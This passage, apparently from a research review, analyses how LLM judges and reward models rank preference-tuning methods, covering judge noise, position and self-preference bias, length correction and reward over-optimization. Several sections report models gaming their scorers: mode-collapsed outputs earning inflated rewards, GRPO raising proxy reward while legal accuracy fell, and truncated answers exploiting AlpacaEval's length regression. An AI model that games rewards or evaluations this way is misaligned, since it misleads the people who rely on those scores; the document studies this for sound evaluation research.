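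When Yorke reran GPT-4.1 as the judge on Arena-Hard v2.0, 21% of outcomes changed, a much larger share. The experiment compared GPT-4.1 mini with o3-mini, which are nearly equal on this benchmark, so many prompts were close calls. Each outcome also combined two verdicts, one for each order of the answers. Outcomes changed 43% of the time when a previous run had ended in an exact tie, but only about 5% of the time for the clearest wins and losses.

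Between the first two runs, judgments on 56 prompts moved toward GPT-4.1 mini and judgments on 49 moved toward o3-mini. GPT-4.1 mini scored 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 overall in the three runs, a standard deviation of 0.6 points. That is small compared with the sampling error of about 2 points from using only 500 prompts, but large enough to reorder methods that are a few tenths of a point apart.

### Changing the instructions or the judge model

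Yorke also measured how much the judge's instructions matter by testing eight versions of them on the same stored answers. Each version used either Arena-Hard's criteria or criteria that put accuracy first, required either reasoning before the verdict or only a verdict, and either described the task as coding assistance or did not describe it.

Many outcomes change when the judge runs again with the same instructions, so a raw count of changed outcomes would overstate the effect of changing the instructions. Yorke therefore measures how often each version's outcomes change on a rerun and subtracts the average of the two versions' rates. For example, 41.6% of outcomes differ between bare verdicts and the default version. The rerun rates are 5.6% for bare verdicts and 21.2% for the default. Subtracting their average, 13.4%, leaves an excess of 28.2 percentage points.

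| Change from GPT-4.1 with default instructions | Change in overall score | Outcomes that change | Excess over reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the coding description | +0.5 | 23.3% | 3.8 points |
| Put accuracy first | −0.5 | 26.9% | 6.7 points |
| Bare verdict | −4.1 | 41.6% | 28.2 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 0.2 in size | 38.3% | 19.0 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | −4.0 | 35.0% | about 16 points |

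(Yorke ran the Gemini and Claude judges once each, months before the main experiment. Their excess is the change rate minus the rerun rate of GPT-4.1 alone.)

Replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini changed almost twice as many outcomes as rerunning GPT-4.1 did, but hardly changed the total. With all of these judges, most changes were to or from a tie. But Gemini and Claude each reversed the winner on about 8% of prompts, compared with 2% when GPT-4.1 was rerun.

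Yorke tested only one pair of models, so these results can't show whether a different judge would reorder several methods. A different judge can do this only if it changes some methods' scores more than others. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) asked ten models to classify 600 answers to questions as correct or incorrect. Switching the judge model changed leniency by up to 56.1 percentage points but rarely affected accuracy. A more lenient judge need not reorder the methods, because it may raise all their scores by a similar amount.

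Judges also differ in how well they recognize good answers, and this depends on the task. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on three sets of answer pairs with known labels. It measured their agreement with the labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth at matching MT-Bench's human preferences, with a kappa of 0.47. On JudgeBench, where the labels reflect objective correctness, it ranked twentieth with 0.28, while GPT-4.1 scored 0.49 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.88. A judge's good results on everyday questions are therefore weak evidence that it will judge answers to Arena-Hard's technical prompts well.

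### Position bias

Position bias is a judge's tendency to prefer an answer because it comes first or second. Zheng and colleagues tested for it in 2023 by having one model write two similar answers to each question. When they reversed the order of the answers, GPT-4, as the judge, gave a consistent verdict only 65% of the time.

Norman and colleagues showed their judges each pair of answers in both orders, so a judge without position bias should choose each position half the time. The favored position won 50.2% of the time with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 55.3% with GPT-4.1, 62.5% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 69.2% with Qwen 3 8B. Qwen was also the most repeatable judge they tested, with a test-retest score of 0.992, because a judge that always picks the first answer is perfectly consistent. Consistent verdicts across reruns therefore don't show that a judge is accurate.

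The order of the answers matters more on harder questions. When the order was reversed, half of the judges changed more than 9% of their verdicts on MT-Bench and more than 17% on JudgeBench, which is harder. GPT-4o mini changed 12.7% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 38% on JudgeBench.

Position bias should rarely reorder tuning methods, though, because Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2 balance the positions. Suppose position alone decides a fifth of the verdicts. A method that would otherwise win 30% of comparisons then scores $0.8 \times 30 + 0.2 \times 50 = 34\%$, and one that would win 20% scores 26%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 8, but the order stays the same. Position bias therefore causes swaps mainly by narrowing gaps, which makes them easier for noise to reverse.

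### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favor its own answers, or answers that resemble them. To measure it, researchers need to know how good the answers are, since a strong model may deserve the high rating it gives itself. Zheng and colleagues compared model judgments with human votes. GPT-4's win rate was about 10% higher when GPT-4 was the judge than when humans were, and Claude-v1's was about 25% higher when Claude-v1 was. GPT-3.5 did not favor itself. The team considered the data too limited to establish a bias.

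Kargi and Salinas cite a Gemini 2.5 model whose Arena-Hard score fell 30 points when the judge changed, which moved it from second place to eighth. This may be an example of a judge favoring its own answers. Arena-Hard's two standard judges are now Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4.1, so the higher score presumably comes from Gemini judging itself. But Gemini 2.5 Pro has a higher kappa than GPT-4.1 on JudgeBench, 0.60 against 0.49. It may recognize correct answers that GPT-4.1 misses, so we can't tell from the size of the fall how much of it is bias.

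When the tested models are all tuned from one 8-billion-parameter model, the judge is not one of them. On AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo is both the judge and the baseline, so a preference for its own answers would lower every method's score, probably by similar amounts. The training data seems more likely to change the ranking. GPT-4 supplied the ratings in UltraFeedback, and a model trained with a method that fits those ratings more closely may write answers that GPT judges prefer. A judge from another company would then rank that method lower. To test this, judges from at least two companies would need to score the same set of answers from several methods.

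### Stable rankings and close methods

There is good evidence that rankings can stay the same when the judge changes. Dubois and colleagues, who developed AlpacaEval's length correction, had GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large each judge all three models. All three judges produced the same ranking, and Claude and Mistral both placed GPT-4 Turbo above themselves.

Kargi and Salinas tested eight judges on 55 models from Chatbot Arena. Each judge's ranking of the models had a rank correlation of 0.87 to 0.98 with the human ranking, even though the judges often disagreed with people about individual answers. With hundreds of comparisons per model, most of those errors cancel out.

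Ayyagari's results are less reassuring. On Arena-Hard, tau between Gemini 2.5 Pro and the two Sonnet judges was 0.42 to 0.64, so 8 to 13 of the 45 pairs of models swapped order. These figures are sensitive to a limit on response length that cut off some answers. Ayyagari also listed 15 pairs in which one model should clearly be better, usually because it was newer or from a higher tier. Gemini ranked 12 of them as expected in every run, but only 8 were ranked as expected in every run by every judge that tested them.

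All of these studies compared models from different companies or of different sizes, which are easier to rank than models tuned with different methods from the same starting model. In Kargi and Salinas's data, judges graded each answer on a ten-point scale. The median difference between two models' answers was 1.54 points when one model came from the top quarter of the ranking and the other from the bottom quarter, and 0.61 points when both came from the top quarter.

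The results above allow a rough estimate for close methods. If one run of a judge has a random error of 0.6 points, as in Yorke's experiment, the gap between two methods changes by about 1.2 points from one run to the next. In the GPT-4.1 retest, the changes in the seven scores other than those of CPO and the SFT model had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, or about 3.5 points for the gap between two methods. If these changes follow a normal distribution, the chance that a second evaluation reverses the order is:

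| Gap in the first evaluation | Same judge run again | Retest with a different judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 20% | 39% |
| 3 points | 1% | 20% |
| 5 points | less than 0.1% | 8% |

These numbers rest on only three runs and seven scores. Leaving out CPO probably makes the last column too low, while any differences in the answers make it too high. Even so, close gaps are common. In the main table of the SimPO paper, 29 of the 144 pairs are within 1 point of each other on Arena-Hard, and 69 are within 3 points. Rerunning the same judge should keep most of the order, but a different judge could plausibly reverse many of these pairs.

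Ayyagari recommends running each judge at least five times and reporting results from more than one judge. Averaging repeated runs reduces only the errors in the middle column. A few papers on new methods already use two judges. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025), for instance, uses GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 on AlpacaEval 2 to compare its method with DPO and SimPO.

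## Scoring the same methods with reward models

A reward model can replace the judge when researchers compare methods. Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) did this in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, with more than 3,500 training runs of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. They tried three learning rates, three strengths of the penalty for moving away from the SFT model, and three values of one setting specific to each method. The two tasks were TL;DR, in which the model summarizes Reddit posts, and H/H, a collection of dialogues that people compared for helpfulness and harmlessness.

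For each task, the team selected the best run of every method and compared its responses to 200 prompts with those of the SFT model. Two Gemma reward models, with 2 and 7 billion parameters, picked the winners. These are the win rates, in percent, for 8 of the 18 methods:

| Method | TL;DR, 2B scorer | TL;DR, 7B scorer | H/H, 2B scorer | H/H, 7B scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | 66 | 69 | 48 | 51 |
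| REINFORCE with a baseline | 66 | 69 | 64 | 69 |
| GRPO | 65 | 75 | 63 | 68 |
| Best-of-N cloning | 64 | 68 | 52 | 58 |
| DPO | 62 | 69 | 67 | 69 |
| GPO | 61 | 64 | 46 | 49 |
| PPO | 54 | 58 | 57 | 59 |
| KTO | 52 | 57 | 56 | 59 |

(REINFORCE is an older and simpler online method than PPO. Best-of-N cloning trains the model to imitate the best of several sampled responses. GPO is a family of losses that includes DPO and IPO. The DPO here is online: it collects new preference pairs during training.)

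### Changing the scorer and changing the task

With 18 methods there are 153 pairs. We can count how many of them change order when only the scorer changes, and how many when only the task changes:

| What changes | What stays fixed | Swaps | Swap rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer, from 2B to 7B | TL;DR | 4 | 3% |
| Scorer, from 2B to 7B | H/H | 0 | 0% |
| Task, from TL;DR to H/H | 2B scorer | 32 | 21% |
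| Task, from TL;DR to H/H | 7B scorer | 28 | 18% |

(In each row, between 5 and 11 pairs are tied on at least one side and can't swap.)

Using the larger scorer moves GRPO from third to first on TL;DR but otherwise changes the top ranks little. Changing the task affects the rankings much more. With the 2B scorer, IPO falls from joint first to thirteenth when the task changes, slightly below the SFT model. IPO, GPO and best-of-N cloning account for 25 of the 32 swaps.

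The comparison isn't quite fair, though. Both scorers are Gemma models, so they may share many preferences, and a scorer from another family could disagree more. Changing the task also brings in new prompts and newly trained models. With 200 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and the difference in win rate between two tasks has a standard error of about 5 points. The method used earlier for the SimPO table predicts 19 to 27 swaps from this noise alone, and there were actually 32.

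Noise can therefore explain many of the swaps between tasks, but IPO's 18-point fall is 3.6 standard errors, which is hard to explain by the choice of prompts. It could still be due to the training run. The IPO run selected for H/H had a learning rate ten times that of the TL;DR run, and no weight on IPO's own regularization setting. One run per task isn't enough to show whether IPO is generally bad at this kind of dialogue.

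### What 70% accuracy means

Spangher and colleagues put the accuracy of their scorer at 70%. Suppose it makes its mistakes at random. A method with a true win rate of $w$ then has an expected measured win rate of

$$0.7w + 0.3(1-w) = 0.3 + 0.4w$$

A true gap of 10 points shows up as a gap of 4 points, so sampling noise can reverse it more easily, but the expected order stays the same. Random mistakes also can't push the expected score above 70%. GRPO's 75% on TL;DR exceeds that limit by only about 1.5 standard errors, so it is weak evidence that the scorer favors GRPO.

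Systematic mistakes are more serious because they can favor one method over another. Some models in this study suffered from mode collapse, where a model gives nearly the same output again and again, and the team reports that this sometimes led to artificially high rewards. Its examples of bad outputs include a summary that only repeats the fragment "increa" dozens of times and another that is just the letter "A". The team advises readers to look at win rates as well as the reward curves from training.

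### When the scorer also supplied the training signal

The 2B scorer appears to be the same reward model that guided the training. If the methods had mainly learned to exploit its particular weaknesses, their win rates should fall when a different model does the scoring. Instead, 35 of the 36 win rates are higher with the 7B scorer and one is unchanged, with an average gain of about 4 points. This is good evidence that the methods did not mainly exploit weaknesses specific to the 2B model, though they may still have exploited weaknesses that both models share.

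Offline methods can have the same problem when a reward model chooses their training pairs. In the later SimPO experiments, for example, ArmoRM picked the better and worse responses. A method that fits ArmoRM's preferences more closely should produce responses that ArmoRM scores higher, even where those preferences are mistaken. Ranking the methods by ArmoRM score would therefore partly measure how well each one had learned ArmoRM's labels. GPT-4 Turbo judged those models but had not labeled the pairs, so its ranking could differ.

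### Over-optimization

Reward over-optimization occurs when a model's score on a reward model keeps rising while the quality of its responses falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton ran the classic experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Because human ratings would have cost too much, they replaced people with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used its labels on pairs of responses to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

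They used two kinds of optimization. Best-of-n sampling draws $n$ responses and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest, while PPO changes the language model itself. In both cases the gold reward first rose and then fell as optimization continued. The formulas that fit the gold reward were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \quad \text{and} \quad R_{\text{PPO}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

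Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of responses has moved from the starting model's. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy and the kind of optimization. The first curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and the second at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using samples of up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted the results for samples of up to 60,000.

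This can reverse the ranking of two methods. In a made-up example with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$ on the first curve, the gold reward peaks at $d = 2.5$. One method stops at $d = 2$, where the gold reward is 1.2, and another continues to $d = 4$, where it is 0.8. If the proxy score keeps rising up to $d = 4$, the second method scores higher on the proxy despite its lower gold reward.

Two methods can also have the same proxy score but different gold rewards. Early in training, PPO needed a larger rise in the proxy score than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, but it later peaked at a higher gold reward. PPO also had a much larger KL divergence for the same improvement, so limiting every method to the same KL divergence would not make them equally optimized.

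Simple noise in the proxy can't produce the fall. If the proxy score is the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, the expected gold gain is the proxy gain multiplied by

$$\frac{\text{variance of the gold reward}}{\text{variance of the gold reward} + \text{variance of the noise}}$$

With equal variances, half of the apparent gain is real. The proxy exaggerates the difference between two responses but still ranks them correctly on average. The gold reward can fall only if the errors have a different distribution or depend on the kind of response that optimization favors.

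### Later tests of over-optimization

DPO and related methods also over-optimize, even though they have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by GPT-4 win rates and found that the formula for PPO also fit them. How far a model is trained can therefore affect its method's rank under a judge too. If two methods peak at different points, stopping both after the same number of steps may favor one of them.

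Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-and-proxy design with newer models. A reward model with 70 billion parameters labeled up to 300,000 pairs, and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The gain in gold reward was roughly proportional to

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of labeled pairs and $K$ is the limit on KL divergence. Raising $K$ helps only until it reaches about $\log M$. Beyond that, the data can't support more improvement, and further optimization risks exploiting the proxy. More data raises the ceiling very slowly: going from a thousand pairs to a million multiplies it by only about 1.4. Methods that train on the same pairs face the same ceiling, so a reward model that shows one of them far ahead of several well-tuned rivals deserves a second check.

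*Better Call Reward* found that GRPO training on legal reasoning raised the proxy reward but lowered accuracy on 320 held-out examples by 43 percentage points. Training turned 141 correct answers into wrong ones and only 4 wrong answers into correct ones. The answers also became 86 words longer on average and contained more citations and legal jargon. In a smaller test on 84 examples, accuracy fell early, from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run.

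The three early checkpoints in *Better Call Reward* (2026) show only a decline, without the initial rise that Gao and colleagues found. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that overrates every response by the same amount does no harm, because it still ranks them correctly. Its errors do harm when they favor the responses that optimization produces. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) similarly argues that a proxy must be accurate among the best responses. A reward model with good average accuracy may therefore still rank the strongest methods in the wrong order.

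### How well reward models reproduce human rankings

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested reward models and judges against 16,038 human votes from Chatbot Arena on responses from 20 well-known models. Each reward model or judge picked a winner in the same pairs of responses, and the team compared the resulting ranking of the 20 models with the human one.

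| Scorers | Lowest tau | Median tau | Highest tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 reward models | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| 13 combinations of judge and instructions | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.91 |

(The table leaves out two combined panels of judges and a simple baseline based on response length.)

If no models tied, the median reward model ordered about 16% of the pairs differently from people, and the median judge about 8%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's agreement with people also depended on its instructions, with a tau of 0.88 using Arena-Hard's and 0.72 using AlpacaEval's. These scorers all date from 2024 or earlier, and the 20 models are easier to tell apart than methods that share a starting model.

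A scorer can rank models well even if it is often wrong about single responses. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B agreed with only 56.6% of the individual votes, the lowest share of any scorer, but its ranking had a tau of 0.84, the highest of any reward model. Its mistakes must have largely canceled out across models. InternLM2-7B-Reward agreed with more votes, 62.1%, but its tau was only 0.57.

A reward model's accuracy also varies by task. When Frick and colleagues paired a correct response with an incorrect one, InternLM2-7B-Reward scored the correct one higher 73% of the time on competition math but only 44% of the time on a coding test, which is worse than guessing. On that coding test, many of the reward models eventually picked worse programs as they were given more candidates. Ranking methods with one of these models could therefore place a method lower for writing better code.

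### Good scorers and good teachers

The same study tested whether reward models that rank models well are also useful for training. The team used each of nine reward models to select preference pairs from the same set of responses, then tuned a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each resulting set of pairs with DPO. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then cast 12,190 votes on the tuned models and three untuned ones. A higher Arena score means a model won more often, after adjusting for the strength of its opponents.

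| Reward model that chose the pairs | Agreement with single votes | Tau with the human ranking | Arena score after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.82 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 0.78 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 62.1% | 0.57 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-8B | 59.1% | 0.52 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 60.6% | 0.77 | 1189 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 0.72 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.84 | 1173 |
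| InternLM2-20B | 61.0% | 0.56 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 59.3% | 0.68 | 1172 |

The untuned model scored 1178, so the last four reward models brought no measurable benefit. Agreement with single votes best predicted the score after DPO, while tau had almost no predictive value. Of the nine reward models, Skywork-Gemma was the best at ranking the 20 models but among the worst for training. DPO learns from single pairs, so mistakes that cancel out in a ranking of models can still harm training. With only nine reward models and intervals of about 9 points either side of each score, the exact order is uncertain. Four of the paper's authors also helped create Athene-70B, which makes an independent repeat more valuable.

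*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found a similar difference between choosing responses and training on rewards. Most of the benchmark's questions ask a reward model to pick the one correct response out of four. The team tested 113 reward models on it and had each one choose the best of 16 responses from a fixed language model. Benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen responses, averaged over seven tests.

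The benchmark scores predicted PPO results much less well. The team ran PPO with 17 of the reward models. Very low scores predicted poor results, but reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similar performance. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the language model came from different lineages, or when their training prompts differed. In those cases, some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores brought little improvement. Malik and colleagues advise copying a good reward model's training recipe instead of using the finished model.

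Newer work also finds that a reward model's benchmark accuracy poorly predicts how well it works in training. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that, on validation tests, reward models that reason before giving a score beat those that don't, but they often lose this advantage or do worse when a language model trains against them. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its own benchmark has rank correlations of 0.26 with best-of-N results and 0.37 with PPO results, while two other benchmarks have correlations of no more than 0.14.

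Ranking finished models is closer to the best-of-16 test than to PPO, because the responses no longer change. But the 0.87 correlation is probably too high for ranking methods, because the 16 responses came from an SFT model that had not trained against any of the reward models and so could not have learned their weaknesses.

### A reward model and a judge that disagree

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *VC-Soup*, scored the same tuned methods with reward models and with GPT-4, and the results conflicted. VC-Soup is a method for making a model both helpful and harmless. It keeps the training pairs on which reward models for the two values agree, tunes a separate model for each value, and averages their weights. One of the methods they compared it with, DPO-LW, adds the DPO losses for the two values together. DPO-LW sometimes had competitive reward-model scores but did badly when GPT-4 compared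 its responses with VC-Soup's.

Xu and colleagues call this an "evaluation-system mismatch". They suggest that the reward models learned different preferences from GPT-4's, and that DPO-LW may exploit their quirks. The first explanation is plausible, because reward models differ a lot in what they detect. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier on each reward model's internal representations of responses to tell harmful responses from harmless ones. Accuracy ranged from 54.5% to 90.9%. Two reward models tied for the lowest score, which suggests that their classifiers simply chose the more common label.

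The idea that DPO-LW exploits the reward models is harder to support. DPO-LW learns from fixed preference pairs, without feedback from a reward model during training. VC-Soup uses reward models both to filter its training pairs and to select its final models, so it had more opportunity to fit their quirks. GPT-4's judgments still favored VC-Soup, so this advantage probably doesn't explain its whole lead.

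How the paper combines rewards can also change the ranking. In an experiment with honesty as a third value, it averages the three raw rewards, although the honesty scores vary far more than the others. By this average, VC-Soup ranks first of ten models, a model tuned only for honesty ranks second, and MVA, another method for combining values, ranks fifth. Dividing each reward by its standard deviation across the ten models keeps VC-Soup first but moves MVA up to third and the honesty model down to fourth.

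The results may also conflict because the reward-model results are average scores, while the GPT-4 results count wins against VC-Soup. These two measures can disagree even with a single scorer. Counting wins by reward-model score on the same 200 test prompts would show how much of the conflict comes from the scorers.

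## Experiments on response length and style

Preference tuning usually makes a model write longer answers, and many judges prefer longer answers. If only one of two benchmarks corrects for length, a method that produces long answers can rank high on the uncorrected benchmark and low on the other. AlpacaEval 2 reports win rates with and without a length correction, while the Arena-Hard v0.1 scores in the SimPO paper have no correction. Comparing AlpacaEval 2's uncorrected win rates with the Arena-Hard scores shows how many ranking reversals the correction accounts for.

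### Why tuning makes answers longer

The training data is part of the cause. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) examined 14 common preference datasets and found that the preferred response was generally longer than the rejected one. They also had ten reward models score GPT-4's answers to the same questions. All ten gave detailed answers the highest average score and concise answers the lowest.

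The loss function can add to the effect. DPO adds up log-probabilities over all the tokens in a response, so longer responses produce larger updates and can dominate training. SimPO avoids this by averaging them over the tokens. When Meng and colleagues removed the averaging from SimPO on the Mistral-7B base model, the model's AlpacaEval 2 answers grew from 1,868 to 2,345 characters, and its length-controlled win rate fell from 21.5% to 11.9%.

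Adding the same averaging to DPO raised its length-controlled win rate from 15.1% to 21.0% on that model, but lowered it from 26.8% to 21.7% on Mistral-7B-Instruct. Meng and colleagues attribute the difference to the data. They report a strong preference for longer responses in the first dataset, while the chosen and rejected responses in the second were about equally long.

Tuning doesn't always lengthen answers. With three of the four starting models, all nine tuning methods produced longer AlpacaEval 2 answers than the untuned model. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, six of the nine produced shorter ones.

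Length also explains only part of the gains from tuning. Hu and colleagues compared TÜLU 2 models before and after DPO, which made their answers 39% to 45% longer. Raw win rates rose by 4.7, 6.5 and 8.3 points for the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter models. Against reference answers of similar length, the gains were 3.2, 5.1 and 7.0 points, so at least two thirds of each gain remained.

### How the length-controlled win rate works

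Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdicts. For a tested model $m$, a baseline $b$ and an instruction $x$, the predicted chance that $m$ wins is

$$\sigma\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\left(\frac{\text{len}(z_m) - \text{len}(z_b)}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\right)$$

The first term, $\theta_m - \theta_b$, is the general difference in quality between the two models. In the second term, $z_m$ and $z_b$ are their responses, $s$ is the standard deviation of the length difference, and $\phi_{m,b}$ measures how strongly the verdicts depend on length. The tanh function keeps the length difference between −1 and 1, so each additional sentence matters less than the one before. In the last term, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline, and $\psi_m - \psi_b$ measures how much that difficulty affects the comparison.

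To get the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero, as if both responses were equally long, and average the predictions over all 805 instructions:

$$100 \times \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sigma\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\big)\right]$$

For example, suppose the quality term is −0.5, $\phi$ is 0.8, and the tested model's response is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Ignoring the instruction term, the predicted win rate is $\sigma(-0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.76)$, or about 53%. Without the length term, it is $\sigma(-0.5)$, or 38%. A model compared with itself still scores 50%, and swapping the two models still turns a win rate of 38% into 62%.

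The instruction difficulties come from one regression across the whole leaderboard. The other coefficients are then fitted separately for each model, so adding a new model doesn't change the old scores.

To see whether the correction makes the benchmark harder to game, Dubois and colleagues asked models to be either concise or as detailed as possible. GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while its length-controlled win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. Across all the models tested, the correction reduced the relative variation between prompts from 25% to 10%. However, asking Claude 2.1 for detail still raised its length-controlled win rate from 25.3% to 30.3%.

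The correction also raised the rank correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although the improvement was not quite significant (p = 0.07). Many proprietary models, which wrote shorter answers, moved up the leaderboard. Several open models tuned on preferences moved down, which suggests that longer answers had raised their scores.

A length correction can itself be gamed. Dubois and colleagues cut most of a GPT-4 model's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only good ones about as long as the baseline's. Without a penalty on large values of $\phi$, the regression attributed the losses to the short length and raised the score from 3.7% to 25.9%. A small penalty reduced this to 12.2%. They also tried computing separate win rates for longer and shorter answers and averaging the two, but that method was much easier to exploit and correlated less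 well with human votes.

### Swaps with and without the correction

Among the nine methods in the SimPO paper's main table, using raw win rates reduces the number of swaps with Arena-Hard from 38 to 23:

| Starting model | Length-controlled against Arena-Hard | Raw against Arena-Hard | Length-controlled against raw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 20 | 7 | 12 |
| Mistral-7B (base) | 9 | 8 | 3 |
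| Llama-3-8B (base) | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Total swaps in 144 pairs | 38 | 23 | 20 |

Mistral-7B-Instruct accounts for 13 of the 15-swap decrease, and the other three models together go from 18 swaps to 16. Of the 23 remaining swaps, 22 are among the eight methods other than SimPO, which is about the number due to sampling noise in the earlier estimate. The scores in the paper's appendix show a similar decrease, from 35 swaps to 20. In the later Llama-3-8B-Instruct experiments with ArmoRM labels, the number falls from 9 to 6.

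The last column compares two scores calculated from the same verdicts on the same answers. New noise from prompts, training or judging can't cause those 20 swaps. The correction itself reorders the methods, and on Mistral-7B-Instruct it closely follows their length:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 length, characters | Raw | Length-controlled | Change | Arena-Hard length, tokens | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
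| CPO | 3,245 | 28.8 | 23.8 | −5.0 | 812 | 22.6 |
| SimPO | 2,193 | 34.8 | 32.1 | −2.7 | 539 | 21.0 |
| SLiC-HF | 2,088 | 24.6 | 24.1 | −0.5 | 578 | 18.9 |
| IPO | 2,024 | 20.3 | 20.3 | 0.0 | 740 | 16.2 |
| ORPO | 2,022 | 24.9 | 24.5 | −0.4 | 527 | 20.8 |
| RRHF | 1,927 | 24.8 | 25.3 | +0.5 | 517 | 18.1 |
| KTO | 1,901 | 23.6 | 24.5 | +0.9 | 496 | 17.9 |
| DPO | 1,808 | 24.9 | 26.8 | +1.9 | 518 | 16.3 |
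| R-DPO | 1,784 | 24.5 | 27.3 | +2.8 | 495 | 16.1 |

Six of the methods have raw win rates between 23.6% and 24.9%, too close to rank reliably. The correction ranks them almost exactly from shortest to longest answers, while Arena-Hard ranks them in nearly the opposite order. Arena-Hard reverses 12 of the 15 pairs relative to the corrected ranking and 5 relative to the raw ranking. An arbitrary order would reverse 7.5 pairs on average, so the lower count doesn't mean that raw win rates rank these six methods well.

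Meng and colleagues say SimPO's length-controlled win rate is consistently higher than its raw win rate, and take this as a sign that SimPO barely exploits length. The length-controlled rate is higher for the other three starting models, but not for this one.

### What length explains about CPO

CPO is the clearest case of a method whose rank depends on length control. On AlpacaEval 2, it ranks second by raw win rate but eighth after length control. It ranks first on Arena-Hard, so seven methods swap order with it between the two benchmarks when length control is applied, but only one does when raw win rates are used.

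The remaining swap is between CPO and SimPO. CPO's answers are about 50% longer, but SimPO leads on AlpacaEval 2 even without the length correction. Length could therefore explain the swap only if Arena-Hard's judge favored long answers more strongly than AlpacaEval 2's does. Chance is at least as good an explanation, since CPO's lead on Arena-Hard is less than one standard error.

Results from the other starting models are also evidence against a simple length effect on Arena-Hard. CPO produced the longest Arena-Hard answers of the nine methods with all four models, but it ranked fifth or lower with the other three. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, IPO produced the second-longest answers and ranked eighth, while ORPO beat DPO by 4.5 points with answers only nine tokens longer. The rank correlation between length and Arena-Hard score, calculated from the appendix scores, is 0.55 for Mistral-7B-Instruct,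 close to zero for the two base models and −0.42 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

Length correction can also reorder methods within a single benchmark. *SP2DPO* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of giving each training pair its own value of DPO's $\beta$. Among its four tuned versions of Qwen3-4B, five of the six pairwise rankings reverse between raw and length-controlled win rates. The version with the best length-controlled win rate, 7.55%, has the lowest raw win rate, 18.01%. All four are within 1.6 points of each other on either measure, so the order is uncertain on both.

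### Length control compared with human votes

Hu and colleagues tested the correction more directly by prompting a model in three ways: for concise answers, for detailed answers, and for answers that were detailed, relevant and logical. Twenty-five people working in technology compared these answers with GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary ones, and GPT-4 Turbo judged the same comparisons.

They also proposed an alternative called AdapAlpaca, which changes the reference answer instead of correcting the score. GPT-4 Turbo writes five reference answers to every instruction, in ranges from 0–200 to 800–1,000 words. Each tested answer is then compared with the reference in its own range. The last two columns show these matched comparisons:

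| Model and prompt | Human votes | Raw | Length-controlled | Human votes, matched length | Judge, matched length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, detailed and logical | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 58.9 | 57.8 |
| Llama-3-70B, concise | 5.7 | 11.1 | 25.7 | 7.2 | 6.1 |
| Llama-3-70B, detailed | 46.1 | 50.8 | 38.6 | 42.0 | 43.0 |
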